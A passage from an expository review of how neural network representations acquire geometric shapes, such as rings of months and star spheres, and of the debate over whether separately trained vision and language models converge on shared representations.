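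KL divergence also limits the logit distance if every probability is at least τ, but the bound includes a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 possible answers, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, which makes the bound almost useless for language models.

They tested the practical consequences by training student networks to imitate a teacher network on artificial pictures of birds. The teacher had learned both the species and an attribute such as the colour of the crest. They then measured how accurately a linear probe could read the attribute from each network.

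| Network | Accuracy on species | Accuracy of attribute probe | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained to match probabilities (KL) | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained to match logits (absolute differences) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained to match logits (squared differences) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 3%. The student trained on probabilities classified the birds at least as well as its teacher, but it lost almost all the linearly readable information about the attribute. By the same reasoning, a truth probe that works on a large language model might have no counterpart in a smaller model trained to imitate its outputs. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

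The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often training leads to it. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that pretrained models have nearly the same representations up to simple transformations. It also reports that independent component analysis, which searches for axes whose values are statistically independent, can often narrow the remaining linear freedom to the order of the axes and which end of each is positive.

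### The weights that training actually produced

One reply is that people use the one network that training produced, not the whole family of equivalent networks, and the angles and distances in that network are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they attribute those facts to the weights together with the training process that produced them, not to the function the network computes.

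The reply seems sufficient for someone who wants to monitor or steer one particular model. If adding a certain vector reliably makes that model's answers more truthful, it doesn't matter that a copy of the model rewritten in different coordinates would need a different vector. Comparing vectors across studies needs more care, because some steering methods standardise a vector's length and others keep its measured length, so the same stated strength can mean changes of different sizes.

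The reply doesn't justify general claims. Truth and sentiment may be perpendicular in one trained model but not in another with the same abilities. To show that the two are perpendicular in language models generally, researchers need to find the same angle across several training runs with different random starting weights. Yao and colleagues say that researchers rarely check this.

There is some reason to expect separate training runs to agree, because training doesn't pick at random from the weights that compute a function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks could compute similar functions with different representations, and different functions with similar representations. But networks that kept working when noise disturbed their weights had much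 less freedom and had to use task-specific representations. If the training of large models also favours weights that tolerate noise, separate runs could agree on angles that the function doesn't determine.

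## Where the shapes come from

If separately trained models agree on angles that their outputs do not determine, something else must produce those angles. One candidate is the world, since months run in a cycle and a ring represents that naturally. Another is the text, in which some words occur together more often than others. A third is compression, because a network has to fit many features into few dimensions. These explanations can all be partly true, since the seasons affect what people write, but they have different implications for when a ring should appear and how reliably it reflects the world.

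### Rings from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word-embedding models. These give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. To a good approximation, they choose vectors whose dot products match the following score for words i and j:

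M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. The score is zero for pairs that co-occur at chance level and positive for pairs that co-occur more often.

For a pair of months, this score depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February, for example, score about the same as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. The symmetry is a property of the text and doesn't depend on which network is trained on it.

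Four seasons are enough to show how this produces a ring. Suppose the score is 3 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying an eigenvector by this matrix scales every number in it by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. For example, the matrix turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (2, 0, −2, 0), so the eigenvalue is 2. Scaling an eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue turns it into coordinates.

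| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Coordinates for winter, spring, summer, autumn |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | √2, √2, √2, √2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The next two place the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which form a ring in calendar order. With the shared coordinate included, winter is (√2, 1, 0) and spring is (√2, 0, 1). The dot product of winter with itself is 2 + 1 = 3, with spring 2 + 0 = 2, and with summer 2 − 1 = 1, matching the matrix.

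Any scores with the same symmetry have the same eigenvectors, and only the eigenvalues change. If the scores are a, b and c instead of 3, 2 and 1, the eigenvalues are a + 2b + c, a − c (twice) and a − 2b + c. With scores of 3, 1 and 1, the last three eigenvalues are all 2 and the seasons form a tetrahedron, so symmetry alone doesn't make the ring dominate. The ring dominates when the score falls steadily with the interval. With scores of 4, 2 and 1, the last eigenvalue is 1, which bends the ring into a saddle by raising winter and summer by ½ and lowering spring and autumn by ½.

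The twelve months work the same way. Their coordinates are waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. The slowest waves are the largest because the score falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. For places, the slowest waves run across the whole map, so a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from them.

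Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, on the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and on the language model Gemma 2 2B. The shapes matched well, although the predicted sizes were often wrong. One exception was "May", which sat off the ring of months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moved close to the ring when the prompt made clear that it was a month. Another exception was the curve for years, which had kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has a great many articles.

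These results bear on the sceptics' argument about rotating a ring. The statistics of text push the representations of the months towards a symmetrical shape, which Churchland thought training was very unlikely to produce. Irregularities such as "May" break the symmetry only slightly.

### Why the ring survives without its own data

In their most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues removed the data on how often months co-occur with each other, from which the ring was supposed to come. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the matrix rather than the text. They set the score of every pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a ring in the right order, and the dot products between months were close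 to the erased scores.

Their explanation is that the time of year is a hidden variable affecting many words. "Ski" is more common in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. If t is the time of year and tᵢ is the time when word i is most common, they assume that

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is positive near the word's peak and negative far from it. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their peaks. The symmetry then follows from the hidden variable and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

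Adding one companion word for each season in the example, such as "ski" for winter and "beach" for summer, shows how this protects the ring. The companions have the same scores of 3, 2 and 1 with the seasons and with one another. Even if all sixteen scores among the seasons themselves are 2, and so carry no information about order, the three strongest eigenvectors place the seasons on a ring in the right order. The seasons lie at 62% of the companions' distance from the centre with one companion per season, and at 92% with ten.

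The results on real data were similar. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The ring survives only because the embeddings are compressed. In the theory, vectors with enough dimensions to match every score would also match the erased ones, and the ring would disappear. So even this account, which explains rings in terms of text, relies partly on compression.

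The proofs cover word embeddings, and the match with language models is empirical. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests a reason for the match. The attention between words, averaged over a large body of text, correlates strongly with how often the words co-occur. Similar reasoning applies to other shapes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* describes earlier work in which yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, produce the parallelogram containing "king" and "queen".

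### Chords and stars

The months have the simplest kind of symmetry, a cycle of shifts. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other groups, including the continuous group of rotations in three dimensions. Their condition is that applying any transformation g in the group to both words leaves their score unchanged:

M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y)

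They prove that the embedding's coordinates then come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the basic ways a group can act on a space that cannot be split into smaller independent parts. For a cycle, these are the waves described above. The group determines which shapes are possible, and the statistics determine how large each one is.

Storan and colleagues' musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion swaps major with minor. They replaced each score with its average over the group of transpositions and inversions, much as Pitts and McCulloch averaged over versions of a figure. The averaged scores accounted for 82% of the variation in the original ones, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close.

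The largest shape in the embedding is the circle of fifths, on which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. The symmetry is equally compatible with a circle in semitone order, so the order comes from how Bach used the chords. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98, but this adds little to the 82%, because nearly symmetrical statistics guarantee a close match. The same circle also appeared inside ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. This result is more informative because the theorem doesn't cover transformers.

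The celestial example comes from *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026). They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, a linear map from the activation vectors to a sphere predicted the positions of objects left out of the fitting. At best, the median error was 12° to 21°, compared with a typical constellation radius of 10° to 15°. The sphere was prominent only when the prompts were about what was nearby in the sky. With general astronomy prompts, it almost disappeared from the main directions of variation.

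If the similarity between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere with ripples. The ripples are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of the faster waves on a ring. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in the expected order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the angle accounted for about half the variation in similarity, so the symmetry is only approximate.

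They also looked for the sphere in text. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of celestial names had almost no relation to the objects' positions. Four stargazing guides, totaling only 131,000 words, produced a rough sphere. Its average cosine with the true positions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral.

The guides are weaker evidence than those numbers suggest, because Storan and colleagues chose them from 24 astronomy books for having co-occurrences that correlated with the true angles, which built in some of the agreement. The guides show that ordinary text can contain the sphere, but not that Mistral learned it from such text. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large model's training data could plausibly include that much.

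### Rings from compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that a ring can form without any circular feature. They represented each Wikipedia passage as a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained, then trained a small network to compress this list through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. Each word had a single direction in that layer, so the features were one-dimensional by design.

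Prieto and colleagues show that interference between features in superposition can help a network when the features are correlated, whereas the usual account treats it as noise that the network must filter out. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas", which is useful because the two often occur together. If all twelve months are present, as in a list, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. Arranging the months so that they support their neighbours in this way puts them on a ring.

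With artificial data for twelve months, the arrangement depended on the number of dimensions:

- With fewer than six dimensions, the months formed a ring.
- With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The network could then remove the negative interference by replacing negative numbers with zero.
- With twelve, every month had its own perpendicular direction and the ring was gone.

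In the Wikipedia networks, too, the structure among the months disappeared as the narrow layer grew. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, helped preserve structure among related words. Storing d features separately requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them all onto m shared dimensions requires only about m.

Twelve one-dimensional features can form a ring simply by having correlated directions, which weakens the case that rings refute the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that a curve can also come from how strongly features are active together, regardless of their directions. It finds such curves by plotting the activation strengths of small sets of sparse-autoencoder features for colour. The researchers chose those features by looking for interesting shapes, so the plots show that such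 curves can occur but not how common they are.

Compression can also produce ripples. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model counts the characters in a line of text. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are similar again. The paper shows that this pattern arises whenever many vectors have to fit into a few dimensions.

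### Telling the accounts apart

Both accounts trace the ring to correlations between words, and their mathematics is nearly the same. Each keeps the strongest patterns in a table of co-occurrences and discards the rest. With enough room to keep everything, word-embedding models would still give the seasons dot products of 3, 2 and 1, but Prieto's network would make all the seasons perpendicular to one another. Its task is to rebuild the list of words, which it can then do best by storing each word separately.

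| Source of the ring | What should remove it |
|---|---|
| Symmetry in co-occurrence | Removing the seasonal pattern from the whole vocabulary, not only from the months |
| Compression of correlated features | Giving every feature its own dimension |

Finding a ring in a language model can't show which of the two accounts is correct. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so it is in the compressed range where both accounts predict a ring.

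In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that compression isn't always necessary for these shapes to form. They trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are directly linked. In one graph, thousands of separate paths start from a single centre. Networks trained only on the links gave similar vectors to the first and last points of the same path, although those points never appeared together in training.

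A lookup table of links would have been enough for the task, and the networks had the capacity to store one. On small graphs, wide networks could learn such a table in two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry still emerged when the researchers switched off weight decay. In a simple two-layer model, they trace it to training's tendency to strengthen patterns that vary slowly across the graph, much like the once-a-year wave for months. They don't yet know why the geometry emerges in transformers.

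This seems to conflict with Prieto and colleagues' finding that extra room removes the ring, but the tasks differ. Rebuilding a list rewards a network for keeping words separate, while predicting a point's neighbours rewards it for relating points to one another. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, so compression may matter less to their rings than Prieto's experiments suggest, although nobody has tested this directly.

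Shapes can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so there were no co-occurrences to learn from. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe could locate cities it hadn't seen, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network learned coordinates because calculating directions requires something like them.

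### Does the shape mirror the world?

The city network's map mirrors geography because the correct answers it learned from did. A language model learns from text, so its shapes can mirror the world only as far as the text does. Barenholtz (2026) measured how much geography can be recovered from word associations alone in *World Properties without World Models*. He took 39,585 places that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models contain maps, and trained the same kind of linear probe on three representations of their names.

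| Representation | R² for latitude and longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One fixed vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Activation vectors from Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of the associations have little to do with geography itself. For example, names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising".

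Llama's advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country. A predictor given only each place's country would score 0.96 or higher, and within countries even Llama ordered places poorly. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates less accurately than guessing their average would. This is weaker evidence against a map than it seems, because we wouldn't expect a linear probe fitted to some continents to work on another if the coordinates are stored as waves, as Karkada's theory proposes.

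A shape learned from text can still reflect the world. Text about December mentions skiing because of the weather, so the ring of months reflects the actual cycle of the year, though only indirectly. The limits are clearer in the sky sphere. The stars' distances from Earth vary by a factor of about a thousand, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no consistent relation between a star's real distance and its distance from the centre of the models' sphere, so the models had learned the sky as star charts show it rather than the stars' positions in space.

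Failing to find a shape in a model is also poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding knowledge. The sphere was hardest to find in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but when Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked it directly for coordinates, it placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions.

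## Whether separately trained networks share a geometry

If the shapes inside a network come from the statistics of its data, networks trained on data about the same world should learn similar shapes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the boldest version of this prediction in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if their designs and training tasks differ and some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and networks get better at inferring the objects behind them. Several studies from 2026 dispute how much the networks share.

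### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the set a network can learn. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and if this tendency grows with size, large networks won't use their spare capacity to develop unusual ones.

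They also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. The world is a sequence of events, and each event produces exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, with no loss of information. One network sees only the photographs and another sees only the sentences. Each learns to tell whether two observations came from nearby moments or from random ones. The best solution makes the dot product of two activation vectors equal to the following quantity, plus a constant:

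log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) )

The fraction is how many times more often a and b occur close together than chance predicts. Suppose kitchen scenes and stove scenes occur together four times as often as chance predicts. In each network, the dot product for this pair is then log 4, or about 1.39, plus that network's constant. Because photographs and sentences match one to one, the dot products for every other pair of scenes are also the same in both networks, apart from the constants. The constants cancel when dot products are converted to distances, so every distance is the same in both networks.

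This account is similar to the one that explains the month ring by word counts, but it extends beyond text to other kinds of data. Huh and colleagues illustrate it with colours. A layout calculated from which colours occur together in small photographs roughly matched the layout in language models, and both resembled human colour perception.

Real photographs and sentences don't match one to one, which Huh and colleagues accept as a limitation. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar structure but objects that their representations can't converge to reality, because reality in the idealised world is a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation. This seems to be mainly an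 objection to the wording, since the argument only requires both networks to learn the same table of dot products, which encodes part of that distribution.

### The original scores

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks had more similar geometries than models that did badly.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between vision models and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. Language models that predicted text better had a higher overlap with vision models and did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

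The highest overlap was about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, so the best pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score indicates strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained.

### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher alignment scores without having more in common. Detecting this requires knowing what two unrelated networks would score.

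If neighbour lists overlap only by chance, each item on one list has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the other, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of neighbours per list. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the networks are.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the dot products at once, behaves differently. Its chance level grows with the width of the layers relative to the number of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for randomly paired inputs:

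chance level of CKA = √(p₁p₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If a layer's activation vectors vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along any others, its effective dimension is 100. The table gives the formula's values for 1,024 inputs.

| Effective dimension of both layers | Chance level of neighbour overlap | Chance level of CKA |
|---|---|---|
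| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Depth adds to the problem because researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores tends to be above the highest of 144, so deeper networks look more alike.

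Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that most images have the wrong one. They recompute the score for every pair of layers with the same shuffle, keep the highest, and repeat this many times. Roughly speaking, the threshold is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the raw score is below the threshold. A perfect match still scores 1.

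They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using the original images and captions. The table shows how closely each score tracked the language model's ability before and after calibration.

| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

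Only the scores based on neighbours kept their trend. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks seemed to agree on which points are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence of global convergence but did not rule it out.

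### What happens on larger test sets

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With a million images, a vision model can match the car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make of car, so the two models have different neighbours even though both matches are sensible.

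They kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the average share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 13.5% among 1,024 pairs to 0.8% among 15 million, which is still thousands of times the chance level. When the number of neighbours was instead set at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

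Collection size can't fully explain the collapse, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. Models of the same type still agree on many fine distinctions among images or captions, while a vision model and a language model agree mostly on broad categories.

Better language models also no longer had a clearly higher overlap with DINOv2 at ten neighbours among a million pairs, although the trend returned when the neighbours were 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability. These comparisons held the vision side fixed,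 so they don't show what would happen if vision models improved as well.

Short captions could explain some of the gap, since they leave out much of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions improved alignment. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at around 100 to 250 words. With even longer captions, the correlation between the distances in a vision model and those in a language model was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models.

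They conclude that vision and language models divide the world into similar categories but arrange the details within them differently. But when they compared distances only within categories, the vision–language correlation was 77% to 85% of the correlation between two vision models, a higher proportion than for all distances together. This fits their conclusion poorly, because it means the disagreement can't lie only in how the models arrange similar things.

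### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global structure is misleading, because the measures being compared differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. When only one measure keeps its trend, either difference could be the reason.

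Two networks can be compared globally, without comparing the distances themselves, by counting the links that their minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. Suppose that in one network four points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 5 and D at 7. The tree links A to B, B to C, and C to D. In a second network, B is at 0, A at 1, D at 5 and C at 7, so the tree links B to A, A to D, and D to C. The trees share two of their three links.

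After calibration, the share of common links rose with model ability, much as neighbour overlap did. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which points are related, both locally and globally.

They then required the networks to agree on distances too. Each shared neighbour or link counted in full only if its length was the same in both networks, after adjusting for overall scale. Otherwise its weight was

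exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The test in the last row is so strict that lengths differing by more than a few percent count for almost nothing, which makes the result look dramatic. The figures for τ = 1 suggest that the lengths of shared links typically differ by about 15%, which isn't a large disagreement. More importantly, the trend with ability weakened as the test became stricter. More capable models share more neighbours, but there is much less evidence that they agree more closely on exact distances.

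### Ordering the tests by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree largely because they use tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The table lists the main tests in their exact form, with the strongest at the top.

| What the two networks must share | Where it comes up |
|---|---|
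| Every distance | Huh and colleagues' idealised learners |
| Every distance, apart from overall scale | CKA, in Gröger and colleagues' study |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | None of the four studies |
| Each point's nearest neighbours | Huh, Gröger and Koepke and their colleagues |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | You and colleagues |

If two networks put all distances in the same order, they also have the same neighbours and the same tree. Neither of these two properties implies the other, because networks can agree on the ten nearest neighbours of every point but have different trees, or share a tree but differ on those neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis, as the idealised learners illustrate it, is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, at the top of the table, but its main evidence is for weaker agreement, near the bottom.

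A test also becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the query and the same score therefore reflects agreement on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues measured this with collections of 256 to 16,384 images. Each time the collection doubled, the overlap of ten neighbours fell by about a third for vision–language pairs and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. It hardly changed for language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They conclude that the collapse that Koepke's team reported is at least partly an effect of scale. The collapse still means that vision and language models agree at a coarse scale and much less at a fine one, as Koepke and colleagues also say.

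Comparing spanning trees adds little to measuring neighbour overlap, because a tree always links every point to its nearest neighbour. In the example with four points, the two shared links are nearest-neighbour links, and the trees differ only in the "bridge", the link that joins the two pairs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in real vision–language pairs were nearest-neighbour links, which explains the correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues found between tree scores and neighbour scores. In nearly all cases the networks shared more bridges than chance predicts, but there was no clear evidence that larger models share more of them. The tree results are therefore weak evidence of global convergence.

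Two networks could have the same order of distances but stretch those distances differently. Changing distances of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, for example, preserves every neighbour but can lower CKA. Shi and colleagues checked whether this explains the low scores by looking for the order-preserving change that best matched one network's distances to the other's. It removed only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit. The order of distances therefore also differs between vision and language models.

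### Why global convergence remains open

Gröger's team found that the trend in CKA largely disappears after calibration, but Shi and colleagues show that the calibration itself can make it disappear. The highest score may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends mostly on a different pair, the one with the highest chance level.

Suppose a small model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.50 and a large model's is 0.55. The best-matching layers have a chance level of 0.20 in both cases, but the large model also has a layer elsewhere with a chance level of 0.40. If the threshold equals the highest chance level, the calibrated scores are:

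- small model: (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.38
- large model: (0.55 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.25

The large model now looks less aligned because of a layer unrelated to its best match. If the threshold were 0.20 for both models, the large model would still score higher, at 0.44.

A similar pattern appeared in three of four language model families. The table shows the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

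| Family | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the Pythia family, the raw score grew faster than the chance level, so the trend remained after calibration. Calibration barely affects the trend in neighbour overlap because its chance level is the same in every layer.

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, from either the middle or the end of the networks, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. The loss of the trend isn't good evidence against convergence, because whether the trend disappears depends on how researchers choose the layers and apply the correction.

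The surviving trends are not strong evidence for it either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, and three points can easily line up by chance. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activation vectors. Huh's team clipped extreme values before comparing networks. With clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ in the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When the vectors were only scaled to length 1, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. Even the neighbour trend, the most robust result in the debate, can reverse at a fixed layer when the preparation changes.

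Whether two networks share a geometry can also depend on how they were trained. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The second layer can undo any invertible change to the compressed code, so the task doesn't determine distances between codes. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances within the chosen tolerance, regardless of the amount of data, because the starting weights continued to affect the geometry. When they added weight decay, a routine training choice, runs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more training examples.

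### Shared attributes as the common signal

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why networks would share neighbours but not distances. They propose that networks share a list of which attributes each thing has. This is the sparse form of the linear representation hypothesis, with the added claim that the attributes are the same across networks, although their directions and strengths can differ. Each network's activation vectors also contain some noise.

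Suppose a robin is a small animal that flies, an eagle is an animal that flies and hunts, a shark is an animal that swims and hunts, and a truck has none of these attributes. Each animal has three attributes, and the directions of all the attributes are perpendicular to each other. One network gives every attribute a strength of 1, while another gives "animal" a strength of 2.

| Robin compared with | Shared attributes | Cosine in first network | Cosine in second network |
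|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| shark | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks place the eagle nearest to the robin and the truck furthest from it, but the shark's distance from the robin differs between them. Bangachev and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is small and the attribute directions are close to perpendicular, things that share enough attributes will be neighbours in every network, while other distances can vary.

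They tested this on 30 sets of representations from models of text, images or both. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each set and compared the resulting features across models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for these sparse features than for the original activation vectors, especially between models of different kinds. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that process the same kind of data. This supports the proposal, although a sparse autoencoder might improve agreement by removing noise, whether or not its features are the real attributes.

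The account also predicts that networks should agree more about things they have seen more often, since more examples allow a more accurate estimate of the representation. Bangachev and colleagues tested this with common English words, comparing language models with text-embedding models on groups of 500 words at a time. Alignment was higher for more frequent words, and misalignment shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. Statistical errors typically shrink at this rate, with four times as much data halving the error. The pattern held when they used only words that every model stores as a single unit, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives.

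The word-frequency result shows that alignment depends on the inputs as well as the models, so scores from different test sets are hard to compare. The co-occurrence account of Huh's team can explain this result as well as shared attributes can, because a network can also estimate how often words occur together more accurately for common words.

Bangachev and colleagues have separate objections to the co-occurrence account. Different training sets have different co-occurrences, and it isn't clear why the argument should apply to language models, which learn differently from the idealised learners. Activation vectors with a few thousand dimensions also can't reproduce a co-occurrence table covering billions of items unless the table has a very simple structure. These are good objections to the claim that networks match the table exactly, but they are weaker against an approximate version,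 since word embeddings that keep only the strongest patterns in such a table still arrange the months in a ring.

### Translation without paired examples

All the scores so far require researchers to say which image goes with which caption. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dropped this requirement for text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained their method, vec2vec, to translate vectors from one model's space to another's. It received a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages, so it had no matching pairs to learn from.

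It does this by training small networks that map both spaces into a shared one and back out again. The training rewards translations that meet three conditions:

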